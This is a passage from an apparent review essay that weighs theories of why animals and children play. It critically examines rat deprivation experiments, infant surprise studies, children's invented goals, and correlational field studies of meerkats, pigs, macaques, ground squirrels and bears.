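These experiments changed how much the rats played, whereas the hypothesis is about what happens during play. Another experiment came closer to testing it by varying risk. Male and female rats lived either with companions or without social play from day 21 to day 42, and half of each group also spent time daily in a high-risk play environment. At about 85 days old, the rats that had played in the risky environment differed from the others in cognitive flexibility, and the males among them were better at holding back a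 response. This is some evidence that risk matters as well as company. But a risky environment is also likely to be more interesting, and extra stimulation might have had similar effects.

### How play changes neurons

The other main finding about the brain is anatomical. A young brain also prunes its dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals. Rats that played little when young keep more of these branches in the medial prefrontal cortex than rats that played normally. Pellis and his colleagues at the University of Lethbridge have done much of this work.

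The review *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes an early attempt to separate the effects of play from those of company. Bell and colleagues housed each juvenile rat with one or three siblings, or with one or three adults, which seldom play with the young. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex differed according to whether the juvenile had been able to play, while those in the orbitofrontal cortex differed according to how many companions it had. Play and company therefore appear to have separate effects, at least on the shape of neurons, and a comparison between isolated and normally housed rats would not have distinguished them.

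Living with an adult may itself be stressful, so Stark, Brinkman and colleagues (2022), in *Atypical play experiences in the juvenile period*, instead paired young Long Evans rats with young rats from the Fischer 344 strain, which play much less. The Long Evans rats always had a companion but could play little with it. Their medial prefrontal neurons were less pruned than those of Long Evans rats raised together, in both sexes.

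The change was also narrower than in earlier studies. Neurons in this area have one set of dendrites at the top of the cell and another around its base. Harsher methods had affected both sets, but Stark and colleagues found a difference only in the upper one. They suggest that stress caused the earlier effects on the lower set. If so, the critics of isolation were partly right, and stress caused some of what researchers had attributed to missing play.

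More branches aren't obviously worse. The argument that they are relies on their association with poor social behaviour, which *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023), a review of the rat research, describes as a correlation. Pruning also isn't the same as flexibility, because researchers can observe it without showing that it helps the animal do anything. St John Wallis and colleagues cite one result that bears more directly on adaptability. Medial prefrontal neurons changed shape more in response to nicotine in rats that had been able to play, which suggests that play leaves these neurons more responsive to later experience. However, responding strongly to nicotine is not an obvious advantage.

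### Stress and emotion

If play prepares animals for the unexpected, it should make them steadier under stress as well as more agile. St John Wallis and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats deprived of social play met an aggressive rat later in life. They responded less appropriately than other rats, suffered more injuries and made more distress calls. They also groomed and played less in ordinary social settings, and both behaviours may help rats cope with stress.

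Similarly, hamsters deprived of play were more likely to behave submissively from then on after losing to an aggressive opponent, and an hour of play a day prevented this. The evidence from primates is weaker. St John Wallis and colleagues mention that captive marmosets' stress hormone levels returned to normal faster after a separation if family members had invited them to play more often. The monkeys were not randomly assigned to receive these invitations, so calmer monkeys may have attracted more of them.

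Standard tests of anxiety give this view less support. Marquardt and colleagues put rats in an open arena and on a raised maze with two exposed arms, where anxious rats usually keep to the edges or the enclosed arms. Losing play for up to three and a half weeks in youth made no significant difference to the time rats spent in the exposed areas, although the deprived rats moved about more in some of the tests. This counts against the idea that play makes rats less fearful in general. It is weaker evidence against the claim that play helps them cope with sudden shocks, because a rat on the maze can see the drop and avoid it.

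Good moods might also explain the results, without any role for loss of control. St John Wallis and colleagues connect play with theories that good moods make animals and people more willing to try different responses. After experimenters tickled rats to imitate social play, the rats responded to ambiguous cues as if they expected good outcomes. If play works this way, any regular pleasure might have the same effect, and the falls and reversals would not matter. A passing good mood could not by itself explain differences that appear weeks after deprivation has ended. But St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that an optimistic animal takes more chances, which leads to more good experiences, so an early advantage could sustain itself.

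### Adult behaviour in males and females

Marquardt and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of the divider method, using 196 rats. The divider was a transparent sheet with 98 holes, each 1.5 centimetres across. Some pairs of siblings lived with the divider between them, some rats lived alone, and control pairs shared an ordinary cage. These housing conditions lasted from day 26 to day 40 in the shorter version of the experiment and from day 21 to day 45 in the longer one. All the rats then returned to normal housing with their siblings.

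The clearest effects were on the sexual behaviour of adult males. After the shorter deprivation, males from both the divider and the isolation groups mounted females at a lower rate. After the longer one, they mounted less often in total, and about 40% of them failed to ejaculate in either of two tests, compared with 12.5% of the controls. Because the effects appeared in the divider group as well as the isolation group, Marquardt and colleagues concluded that lack of play was the cause.

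The 40% failure rate is weaker evidence than it looks because Marquardt and colleagues compared each group with the 10% rate typical of male rats in earlier research, not with their own controls. Their published statistics correspond to 1 failure among 8 controls, 4 among 10 rats behind a divider and 5 among 13 isolated rats. If the controls and the other 23 rats did not really differ, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in either direction more than one time in five. The statistics for the shorter experiment correspond to 2 failures among 11 controls and only 1 among 14 rats behind a divider. The reduction in mounting is better supported.

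The result for aggression has a similar problem. After the longer deprivation, the researchers placed a smaller, unfamiliar male in each male's cage. Isolated rats were significantly more aggressive than controls (p = 0.005), but the difference for rats behind a divider was just short of significant (p = 0.056). With only ten rats in each group, play could still have a real effect, but the significant result came from the isolated rats, the group to which the main objection applies.

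Marquardt and colleagues found no effect on females' sexual behaviour or interest in other rats. They conclude that play is more dispensable for females, and suggest that its function differs between the sexes. After a week of deprivation, however, females that had lived behind a divider played much less when given the chance than females that had lived alone (12.7 play events in ten minutes, against 29.0), while males played about equally after either condition. Contact through the holes in the divider seems to have replaced some of what the females were missing.

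Females may still benefit from play. The aggression test used only males, so it cannot show that females were unaffected. Stark, who raised rats with unplayful partners, found the same social deficits in both sexes. Her results may differ from those of Marquardt and colleagues because she observed how adults dealt with unfamiliar rats, whereas much of the 2023 study's evidence concerned mating, which makes different demands on males and females. The females in that study also did not necessarily have less play to lose than the males. According to *Juvenile male rats form preferences based on strain when playing in groups*, males play more than females in mixed groups, but the gap shrinks when rats grow up in same-sex pairs, as they did in that study.

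In one test, both sexes differed from controls. A young rat could press a lever to release its cage-mate from a box into which cold water was dripping. Rats living behind a divider took longer to do this than controls during the first six days, but caught up over the next six. This is roughly what one would expect if play helped animals with unfamiliar problems. However, each group had only four or five animals, and the rats were still without play during the test, so the result is little evidence of lasting effects.

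Other researchers have found less harm from play deprivation. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* reports on normal rats and rats missing a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia. The researchers expected three weeks without social play to make the affected rats worse, but the effects on behaviour were modest. The main exception was sexual mounting, which almost disappeared in the rats missing the gene. The harm from deprivation may therefore depend on the strain, the test and the details of housing, so it would be unwise to rely on the size of any one result.

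### When plenty of play is not enough

Ham, Szabo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality not quantity*, raised male Fischer 344 rats with more playful Long Evans partners to test whether they would play more and benefit from it. The Fischer rats played less than those raised with their own strain, and their play was of lower quality. As adults they had poorer social skills and larger dendritic branches in the medial prefrontal cortex. The two strains play in different styles, and the Fischer rats seem to have gained little from a partner whose style didn't suit them.

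In a 2026 experiment, Ham, Iwaniuk and Pellis looked for differences among rats that all had ample opportunity to play. They raised 54 males in large groups from weaning to adulthood and then watched how each behaved with a stranger. *Early-age social play influences rat cognition* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises the results: about 20% of the rats tended to turn playful encounters into fights, and these rats had less pruned neurons. They had played as often as the others when young and used the same defensive tactics. Ferreira concludes that the benefits of play depend on how well the partners regulate it and take turns, as well as on how much they play.

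The researchers sorted the rats as adults and then looked back at their youth, so an aggressive temperament could also explain the results. It might make a rat play badly, prune less and fight strangers without any of these causing the others. The strain experiments are stronger on this point because the researchers chose each rat's partner.

These findings fit the view that play prepares animals for the unexpected if the loss of control has to be brief and recoverable. A rat whose partner never lets it up experiences many unexpected events but gets no practice at dealing with them. But the findings fit equally well with the view that play teaches rats to take turns and read one another, because when a rat gives up its advantage in a play fight, it loses control and its partner gets a turn.

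Experiments on solitary play would separate the two explanations, but hardly anyone has done them. St John Wallis and colleagues point out that most of the evidence concerns social play, and call for experiments on running, leaping and play with objects. If this hypothesis is right, an animal that grew up with companions but without room to leap should be worse at recovering from a fall. It would be hard to isolate the effect of leaping, because a cage too small for leaping also restricts wrestling and ordinary exercise.

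## The view that play has no training function, or pays off at once

A young goat leaping alone might be practising a skill or learning to recover from falls. It might also leap because it is well fed and safe and has nothing more urgent to do. Some biologists suspect that play began this way, without training animals for anything. Other researchers think play is useful straight away. If so, a search for its benefits in adulthood could easily miss them.

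### Play as a by-product

Burghardt's surplus resource theory proposes that animals play when they have enough resources to spare, including time, safety, stamina and a varied stock of instinctive behaviour. The theory grew out of his work on reptiles, most of which hardly seem to play. A young reptile usually has no parent to feed or protect it, so it has little time for anything but survival. Its metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, and its body is poorly suited to long bouts of vigorous activity. It also has a smaller range of movements to use in play.

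Burghardt's account is broader than Spencer's theory of leftover energy, and it copes better with Groos's objections. Groos's exhausted dogs were short of energy, but they still had food, safety and time. Species would play in different ways because they have different instincts. Burghardt holds that play with no lasting effects can grow out of boredom, immature behaviour, or easily triggered instincts.

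Some of the evidence comes from animals with unusually easy lives. A large turtle at the National Zoo in Washington banged a basketball around its tank for years. Sergio Pellis told Knowable Magazine that octopuses don't seem to play much in the wild, where they are presumably busy hiding and eating, but play readily with toys in a tank. He also said that howler monkeys, unlike the fruit-eating spider monkeys nearby, rarely play because they spend so much time digesting their high-fibre food.

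These comparisons fit the theory, but a tank also provides toys, boredom and a human observer. The comparisons also don't distinguish the theory from the practice hypothesis, because in Mallpress and Špinka's model play improves ability and animals still do much of it while a parent is feeding them. Spare resources may explain when animals are able to play, but that would not establish whether they gain anything from it.

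A related argument is that play may be a side effect of other traits. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called traits that exist only as side effects "spandrels", after the roughly triangular spaces left over when a builder sets a dome on arches. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the term to dolphins, which blow bubbles to trap fish and may continue to do so when there are no fish around. Jean-Baptiste Leca, who studies macaques that clack stones together, suggested to Knowable Magazine that young animals' appetite for novelty, which helps them find food, can also lead them to play. He has so far seen no evidence that the stone play helps the monkeys with practical tasks such as cracking nuts.

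*Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (2024), a study of wild orangutans, gives the standard objection that play is too common and uses too many resources to be a by-product. But play is rare outside mammals and birds, according to *How play makes for a more adaptable brain*. The objection about resources is stronger, because selection tends to remove waste. Still, play may waste little if animals do it only when they have resources to spare. Selection might also be unable to remove play without damaging something useful, such as an urge to blow bubbles that might also help dolphins catch fish.

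### How costly play could spread without a benefit

Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt (2015), in *To play or not to play?*, used a computer simulation to test whether play could evolve even if it did not directly benefit the player. Their simulated animals reproduce asexually, breed once and then die. Each animal rests until its energy falls below a threshold, then forages. Its success depends on its skill and on how much food remains. The food runs down during each generation and returns for the next.

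The researchers then introduced a mutant that sometimes plays. Playing uses energy and is more likely than resting to kill the animal, and in the first version of the model it has no direct benefit. The mutation still spread to the whole population, although the animals spent only a small share of their time playing.

Mallpress and Špinka attribute this result to the limited food supply. Players use up the food faster, and the animals that don't play suffer. Presumably a player gets hungry sooner and goes out to forage while food is still plentiful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that animals in a population without play leave 2 offspring each. If players leave 1.9 and the non-players around them leave 1.8, play becomes more common even though everyone is worse off. Biologists call this spite, meaning behaviour that harms the animal doing it but harms others more.

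In another version, play improved foraging skill. It evolved quickly and the animals spent more time on it, but eventually the population of players collapsed and play disappeared. Only useless play lasted in this model, probably in large part because the animals could exhaust their food supply. The model also leaves out social play, and its low rate of useless play is a poor match for young mammals that play for much of the day. Still, it weakens the argument that any behavior that uses time or energy must have a benefit.

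### Why present use does not reveal the original function

Play that began as a by-product can later gain a function. For example, young animals might leap about for no reason, and some might inherit a tendency to leap in ways that happen to strengthen their legs. If stronger legs help them survive, that way of leaping will spread, and after many generations the play may have become good exercise.

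Burghardt distinguishes three levels of play, with no sharp boundaries between them. Primary-process play need not have long-term effects. Secondary-process play maintains an animal's condition, as regular exercise does. Tertiary-process play may be crucial to reaching a stage of development. His example is an infant learning to walk. Burghardt suggests that selection turned some primary-process play into the more useful kinds, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which play belongs at which level.

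In *Modeling play*, Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues (2015) argue that play arose several times and then changed in different ways in different lineages. If so, looking for a single function of play is a mistake. A benefit found in rats today would not explain why the ancestors of rats first played, and would be weak evidence about turtles. The origin of play also would not show what it does now, because play could have begun as a by-product and still have become essential to some species.

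Surplus resource theory is hard to refute with evidence about skill because it is about how play originated, and it predicts very little about whether a playful animal will become a capable adult. Stronger evidence against it would be that play regularly began in hungry, unsafe lineages with little time to spare, or that animals given ample food, safety and time did not play more.

The stronger claim that play is still only a by-product is easier to test. It predicts that an animal deprived of play, but not of food, exercise or company, will grow up as skilled as one that played. A lasting deficit in a well-controlled deprivation experiment would refute this, but a finding that keen players become better adults would not, since good health could cause both. The rat experiments already count against the claim in rats, to the extent that they separate the effects of missing play from those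 of stress and isolation.

Pellis takes a middle position, suspecting that young rodents need only a little play for the prefrontal cortex to develop fully and that any more is just fun. If so, total deprivation would do harm, but an animal that played a great deal would have no advantage over one that played moderately. That would reconcile the rat experiments with findings that kittens raised with toys do not hunt better and playful young meerkats do not defend territory better.

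### Play that pays off at once

Some possible benefits of play are immediate and involve no learning. The biologist Robert Fagen argued that play helps build muscle and coordination while an animal is still young. Because sick and hungry animals play less, play might also show predators that an animal would be hard to catch, or show potential mates that it is healthy.

Play could also provide information that is useful straight away. Pellis describes young rats as testing whether a partner will chase them and how hard they can nip it before it attacks. An animal might also learn about itself. A kitten's legs grow from week to week, so its knowledge of how far it can jump soon goes out of date. That could explain why kittens keep jumping and adult cats do it less, without assuming that jumping is practice for hunting.

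The best-known experiments on this idea involve human infants. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, studied 110 infants aged 11 months. In one experiment, 40 infants watched a toy do something either ordinary or apparently impossible. Some saw it roll down a ramp towards a wall and either stop in front of the wall or apparently pass through it. Others saw someone push it along a surface, where it either stayed supported or went past the edge and seemed to float. Each infant then had 60 seconds to handle that toy and a new one.

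The infants who had seen a toy do something impossible spent more time with it than with the new toy. Compared with infants who had seen the matching ordinary event, those who saw the toy pass through a wall tended to bang it rather than drop it (p = 0.029), and those who saw it float tended to drop it rather than bang it (p = 0.056). Each group had only ten infants, and the dropping result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The evidence that the effect of surprise depended on the kind of event was much stronger (p = 0.004).

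Stahl and Feigenson concluded that the infants were testing hypotheses. Banging an object is a reasonable way to find out whether it is solid, and dropping it shows whether it falls. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* (2018) offers a simpler interpretation. An unexpected change may make infants try more actions of every sort, as it does in rats, and they may then repeat whichever ones are informative. That explains why infants explore more after a surprise, but less clearly why the two kinds of surprise led to different actions within a minute.

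Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether surprise merely excites infants. They repeated the ramp event with 46 infants, then gave them 30 seconds with the toys. Infants who saw the toy apparently pass through the wall explored it for an average of 3.8 seconds longer than the new toy, while those who saw the wall stop it had almost no preference. The researchers then showed the impossible event to 20 more infants, but turned the wall around afterwards to reveal a large hole. The preference for the surprising toy disappeared. It disappeared again in another group of 20, though the difference from infants who had seen a solid wall was borderline (p = 0.05).

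The infants do seem to have been looking for an explanation, since the hole in the wall should have made little difference if they had merely been excited. The hole does not seem to have distracted them from the toy, because infants in all these groups looked at the wall for about equally long. Among those shown the hole, the ones who looked at it longest were the most likely to prefer the new toy afterwards, while looking longer at a solid wall had no such effect. But Perez and Feigenson measured how long the infants explored each toy, which cannot show whether they banged it to test it or to make the strange event happen again.

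A bigger problem is that this behaviour looks more like exploration than play. The infants lost interest once they had an explanation, whereas a dog chasing a ball for the thousandth time has no comparable question to answer. Stahl and Feigenson did show that surprise improves learning. Infants learned that a toy squeaked if it had just done something impossible, but showed no sign of learning this if it had behaved normally. In that experiment, however, an adult demonstrated the squeak and the infants did not handle the toy. When infants did handle the toys, the researchers did not test what they learned. Evidence from older children is more direct, because it shows that they can draw correct conclusions from what they discover while playing.

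If the benefit of play is information, it should come quickly and be specific. A rat that has just wrestled with a partner should predict that partner's moves better than a rat that has only lived beside the partner. It need not be a better fighter a year later, and what it learned may be useless once the partner has gone. A lack of adult benefit would therefore not count against this view. Evidence against it would be play that brought no immediate gain in knowledge, or play that continued at full strength after there was nothing left to learn.

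### Inventing problems

Children often make things harder for themselves than learning seems to require. They cross a room without touching the floor, or blow peas off a plate. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether this is typical of play. They asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil or a box of stickers, once to help an adult and once as a game. Some pencils were in a cup within easy reach, and others were stuck high on the wall. The stickers were at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet.

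When helping, 82% of the children took the easy option, but when playing, 66% did something unnecessarily difficult. One child went around the spiral five times, once picking up the stickers and putting them back before another lap. Yet the children acted efficiently within the pointless constraints they had adopted. All 13 who chose a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took an indirect route to the stickers kept to the spiral.

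The researchers provided the spiral and suggested a game, so some children may have done what they thought the adult wanted. The difference between playing and helping was clear only with the stickers, where nobody took the long way when helping. With the pencils, 13 of 19 children chose the wall when playing and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could easily be chance.

Chu and Schulz also had children search for a ball that was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve. The single drawer had a 1 in 2 chance of holding the ball, and each of the twelve had a 1 in 24 chance. They report that children searched efficiently when they needed the ball for something, but made the search harder than necessary in play. This may not count against the view that play is an efficient way to gather information, because the play version was hide-and-seek, which leaves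 almost nothing to find out when there is only one drawer. A child who wanted some suspense would also choose the set of twelve.

Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, propose that invented goals, even foolish or impossible ones, are valuable because they give thinking a structure. MIT School of Science's *What's the point of play?*, a report of a talk by Schulz, illustrates this with the board game Clue. Players must work out who committed a murder, where, and with what weapon, so they know what kind of answer they need before they know anything about the crime. The question helps them produce ideas and reject bad ones, whether or not anyone needs the answer. People can also reuse an idea long after they have dropped the goal that led to it.

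Training for the unexpected could explain some of this behaviour, since self-handicapping also makes play harder. But Chu and Schulz note that children handicap themselves even when they have already mastered the movements, and walking around a spiral carries little risk of a fall. Their proposal is mainly about people and would be hard to apply to a kitten playing with string.

The view that play pays off at once predicts little about particular skills. Schulz told Knowable Magazine, "Pretending to fight dragons won't make you any better at fighting dragons." The benefit should appear in the child's thinking while working on the problem. Schulz suspects that play also has wider benefits that are hard to measure, but reviewers have found no consistent advantage for children who do more pretend play. That finding weakens any claim of lasting improvement, but not the narrower claim about thinking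 in the moment.

The experiments so far show that children choose unnecessary problems, but not that these problems help them think. A better test would give all the children the same materials and time, ask only some of them to invent a goal, and compare the plans and ideas they produce. If the children who weren't asked to invent a goal did just as well, the proposal would lose most of its support.

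## Whether animals and children that play more do better later

The practice hypothesis predicts that animals that play a lot when young will be better as adults at whatever they practised. The other theories predict a benefit that appears only when something goes wrong, a benefit that may be gone by adulthood, or no benefit at all.

Experimenters have deprived young rats of play and found some lasting effects. In other species they have seldom managed to prevent play, and have mostly compared individuals that happened to play more with those that played less.

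### Kittens and cheetah cubs

Caro (1980), in *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation*, raised some kittens with toys and others without. The two groups hunted equally well as adults, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If pouncing on objects is practice for hunting, the kittens with toys should have become better hunters.

This design is stronger than most in the field because Caro decided which kittens had toys, so the healthier ones could not end up in the playful group simply by playing more. Cats that had met live prey as kittens were better at catching it as adults, and having their mother present at those meetings also helped. The tests could therefore detect a benefit of early experience, but they showed none from toys.

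Even cats that had practised on live prey as kittens specialised in the kind they had met, and their skill carried over very little to other kinds. Practice on string is therefore unlikely to be good preparation for catching live prey.

Still, a kitten without toys can stalk its littermates or chase its own tail, and it may get enough practice that way. Hunting experience in adulthood also improved the cats' success, so an early advantage might have existed and then disappeared. Caro's result counts against the idea that object play is practice for hunting, and it is what one would expect if object play were a by-product. It has little bearing on the idea that play trains animals for the unexpected, because catching prey in ordinary conditions does little to test how well a cat recovers from a fall or a fright.

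Caro's later observations of cheetah cubs gave more support to the practice hypothesis. According to Reed College's *Adaptive Value*, cubs that stalked and crouched in play also tended to do so in their first attempts at hunting. Cubs that ran long distances in playful chases tended to chase prey farther and were more successful at making contact with it. *Adaptive Value* suggests that play gives some animals a head start in skills that others eventually learn in other ways.

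That would reconcile the cheetah findings with the cat findings. But nobody assigned the cheetahs to play more or less, and a cub with strong legs will run farther in play and in hunting whether or not play improves hunting.

### Meerkats

Meerkats live in groups, and their young wrestle a great deal. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, used a wild population to test several of the more than 30 functions that biologists had proposed for play. Almost all the results were negative. Meerkats that had played more when young were no better later at fighting, hunting or defending territory, and play did not seem to hold groups together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, time spent playing has not predicted less aggression or more cohesion in any species studied, including wallabies and monkeys.

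These findings are also correlations. According to a Natural History account of the meerkat fieldwork, researchers could not test the effects of play by preventing wild meerkats from playing, and attempts to prevent play in captive mammals had disrupted the animals' lives too much for the results to be meaningful.

Mainly Mongoose (2011), a researcher's blog, argues that the negative results are more useful than positive ones would have been. If playful meerkats had won more fights, that would have shown only that they may use play to learn to fight. The finding that they didn't win more rules out that purpose for play in meerkats.

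I'd expect good health to make an animal both playful and successful, and that strengthens the argument.

A link of that kind should have made playful meerkats win more fights even if play taught them nothing, but they did not win more. This still doesn't prove that play taught them nothing, because play also has drawbacks. If it made young meerkats slightly more skilful but slightly smaller, the two effects could cancel out in fights.

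### Pigs

Pigs should be a good species for finding a benefit of play fighting, because they use the same targets and tactics in play fights as in serious ones. In *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020) recorded the play fights of 263 piglets from two weeks of age until weaning, for a total of nine hours per pen. They let some litters mix with a neighbouring litter to increase the variety of partners.

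From these records, the researchers worked out each piglet's position in a network of play partners. They counted how many others it played with and how many invited it to play. They also measured whether its partners were well connected, whether those partners played with one another, and whether the piglet linked animals that otherwise had no contact. At eight weeks old, each pig faced a stranger of similar weight in a contest in an unfamiliar arena. Three days later, the researchers moved the pigs into new groups of 12. They counted skin wounds after the contest, and again one day and three weeks after the move.

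Most of the measures did not predict any outcome. Pigs that had received play invitations from many partners had fewer wounds after the contest (p = 0.01). Those with many partners also tended to have fewer wounds three weeks after the move, but this depended on whether their litter had mixed with another. Playing with piglets from outside the litter made no difference.

The one clear positive result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Five measures and three wound counts allowed about 15 tests, and if those tests were independent, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 14% of the time. Being invited to play may also reflect how other piglets respond to an animal rather than how much it has practised.

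However, the pigs were well short of puberty, and the fights that matter most to wild boars are between adult males in the breeding season. Turner and colleagues also counted only bites that left a mark, so they could not tell whether a pig with few wounds had defended itself well or had met a clumsy opponent. The study gives the practice hypothesis little support in a species where it ought to hold, but it does not rule out a benefit in adulthood.

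Other research on pigs is also mixed. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* cites an earlier experiment in which females that had play-fought more won more contests, while males that had done so won fewer. If play fighting simply gave pigs practice, it should have helped both sexes.

The same paper compares 19 contests between two frequent players with 19 between two infrequent players. The researchers expected frequent players to be better at judging an opponent, so a pig facing a much heavier rival should have given up early, making the fight easier on both pigs. Instead, the frequent players seemed to fight until they reached their own limits, whoever they were facing. The infrequent players followed neither pattern. The researchers suggest that play had taught the frequent players about their own strength. This fits the idea that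 animals use play to find out what they can do, although it was only part of what they had predicted.

### Earlier milestones in monkeys and chimpanzees

The best-known positive result comes from wild Assamese macaques in Thailand. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, recorded how much young monkeys ran, leaped and swung in play, and when they acquired motor skills. They also measured growth from photographs and tracked the natural food supply. Monkeys that played more acquired the skills faster but grew more slowly. Even when food was only moderately short, play accounted for up to 50% of the variation in growth.

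*Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys* (Lee, 2015), a commentary on the study, puts the reduction in growth at 30%. That is much larger than older estimates of the energy or growth animals lose to play. Play made up at most 9% of kittens' daily energy use, and a pronghorn fawn that gave up play would be expected to weigh 7% more at 12 weeks than a playful one.

The macaques kept playing in seasons when food was scarcer, and seem to have grown more slowly as a result. This doesn't fit well with the theory that animals play only with spare energy. The slower growth also makes it less likely that the playful monkeys were more skilled because they were healthier, since healthier monkeys should have grown faster too.

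The study only observed the monkeys, so Lee goes too far in calling it the first to establish that play causes skills to develop. A small, light monkey may find it easier to climb and leap, so slow growth could lead to early skill rather than be a side effect of gaining it. Males also played more, learned faster and grew less than females, so other differences between the sexes could explain part of the association.

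Chimpanzees show a similar pattern. *The relationship between social play and developmental milestones in wild chimpanzees* (2017) draws on 33 years of records from Gombe National Park in Tanzania. Infants that spent more of their time in social play reached several milestones at younger ages: riding on their mothers' backs, travelling independently, spending time away from their mothers, grooming more distant companions and attempting to mate.

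It is not obvious why wrestling with another infant should teach a chimpanzee to ride on its mother's back. An infant that develops quickly for other reasons would reach all these milestones early and also be ready to play sooner. Because play is associated with such a wide range of milestones, general maturity is a serious alternative to practice as an explanation.

Both studies concern the age at which young animals reach a stage, and neither shows that the playful ones became more capable adults. Reaching a stage early could still matter a great deal, since a monkey that climbs well at six months is less likely to fall at that age. That would be a benefit of practice, but it would come during childhood, much as the theories of immediate benefit propose.

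### An experiment on wild ground squirrels

Belding's ground squirrels live in mountain meadows in the western United States. The young come above ground at about four weeks old and do most of their playing in the next two weeks, nearly always with littermates. Because this period is so short, researchers can interfere with play in the wild without caging the animals.

In *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024) disrupted play by walking towards squirrels whenever they began to play, until the squirrels stopped. They left a second group of litters alone. In a third group, they walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. At the beginning and end of the two-week period, a person walked towards each squirrel at one metre per second and recorded the distances at which it noticed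 them and fled.

| Group | Squirrels | Play bouts per hour | Average length of a bout | Change in distance at which they noticed the person | Change in distance at which they fled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 37 | 4.1 | 20.9 seconds | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Disturbed when not playing | 42 | 4.2 | 21.5 seconds | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Disturbed during play | 36 | 2.2 | 9.7 seconds | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

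All the groups became more cautious as they grew, but the squirrels whose play the researchers had interrupted changed least. The difference was clear for fleeing distance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests) but narrowly missed significance for noticing distance (p = 0.06). Earlier studies had found that more playful squirrels became more cautious, and this experiment is better evidence that play contributes to the change.

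However, the researchers interrupted play by walking towards the squirrels, and they tested caution the same way. Squirrels that people had repeatedly approached without harming might have learned that people were not dangerous. The third group was meant to control for this, and it was no bolder than the squirrels left alone. But the walks in that group only crossed the area, while the interruptions and the test were aimed at particular animals. A test with a model hawk or a recorded alarm call would be more convincing.

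The squirrels also played surprisingly little. Multiplying the averages suggests that an undisturbed squirrel played for less than a minute and a half in each hour of observation, and a disrupted one for about 20 seconds. If so little play really shapes a squirrel's response to danger, each minute of it must have a large effect. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions themselves may have affected the results, for example by changing how the squirrels judged risk.

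The result is hard to explain if play does nothing, unless the squirrels had just got used to people. It doesn't fit neatly with the other theories either. Fleeing sooner is not a wrestling movement, so this is not practice in the narrow sense. The theory that play is training for the unexpected does predict that play affects how animals respond emotionally to danger, but one might have expected play to make them calmer. The final test came at the end of the two weeks, so the experiment provides no evidence about adults.

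*Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* (2004) reports that young squirrels climbed larger and larger boxes during the play period, and interprets this as a sign that they choose the most challenging tasks available. That resembles self-handicapping, but squirrels of this age are growing quickly, so they may have climbed larger boxes because they were larger themselves.

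### Survival and breeding

Natural selection acts on survival and reproduction, so a link between play and either of these would matter more than a link between play and any single skill. Robert Fagen and Johanna Fagen looked for a link with survival in brown bears on Admiralty Island in Alaska. The National Institute for Play describes a ten-year field study in which bears that played more were more likely to survive. The Fagens took account of the cubs' physical condition, the supply of salmon and differences between mothers, which makes it less likely that the playful cubs survived only because they were better fed. But rough measures of condition can miss differences in the cubs' health, and the sample was small.

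It is also unclear how play would have kept the bears alive. Ryan and colleagues attribute the effect to fewer stress-related deaths, which would fit the view that play trains animals to cope with shocks. Mallpress and Špinka, who are sympathetic to the practice hypothesis, say the mechanism remains unknown. Lee mentions a similar association between play and survival in elephants.

Ryan and colleagues cite a study of female ground squirrels in which those that had played more when young defended their territory more vigorously as mothers. They were also more likely to raise a litter to weaning in their first year as adults. Young American mink that engaged in more rough play were later better at mating. These are among the few results that reach into adulthood. They fit the idea that play is practice for later life better than the idea that its benefits are purely immediate, although more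 vigorous females might both play more and defend their territory more fiercely.

Researchers ranked young yellow-bellied marmots by which ones came out on top in play, and these ranks predicted which animals were dominant as adults. This association need not involve learning, and it does not show that a marmot would rise in rank by playing more.

### What can create or hide a benefit

Good health can make play look more useful than it is. In one experiment, wild meerkats that received extra food more than doubled their rate of play compared with others, and extra free time did not explain the increase. According to the North American Bear Center's *Why Do Bears Play?*, older bears play in only three circumstances, one of which is when food is very abundant. An animal with plenty to eat is likely to play more and to live longer, even if playing doesn't help it survive.

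The bias can also run the other way. *Play in the domestic cat is enhanced by rationing of the mother* (1990) compared litters from the same mothers when the mothers had unlimited food and when they had about 80% as much. The kittens played more when their mothers were on rations. Kittens also play more with objects after early weaning, including when researchers use a drug to stop the mother's milk for about a day. One explanation is that a kitten whose mother may soon stop feeding it has to prepare for independence sooner. That would support the practice hypothesis. It would also mean that some of the most playful kittens had the hardest start in life, so if they later did no better than other cats, play might still have helped them catch up.

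Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of unplayful cubs survive their first year and 65% of playful ones do. Natural selection would strongly favour play, but a study would need nearly 1,500 cubs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. No field study of play comes near that size. A study of a few dozen animals would almost certainly miss an effect this small, and if it did find one, it would probably overestimate it.

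Adult experience can also close an early gap in skill. Wild cats must hunt to survive, so those that played little can catch up over months of real hunting, and those that never caught up may have died before anyone tested them. A researcher who tests only experienced adults could miss a benefit that saved some animals' lives. Testing young animals repeatedly, from their first hunts, would show whether a gap opens and how long it lasts.

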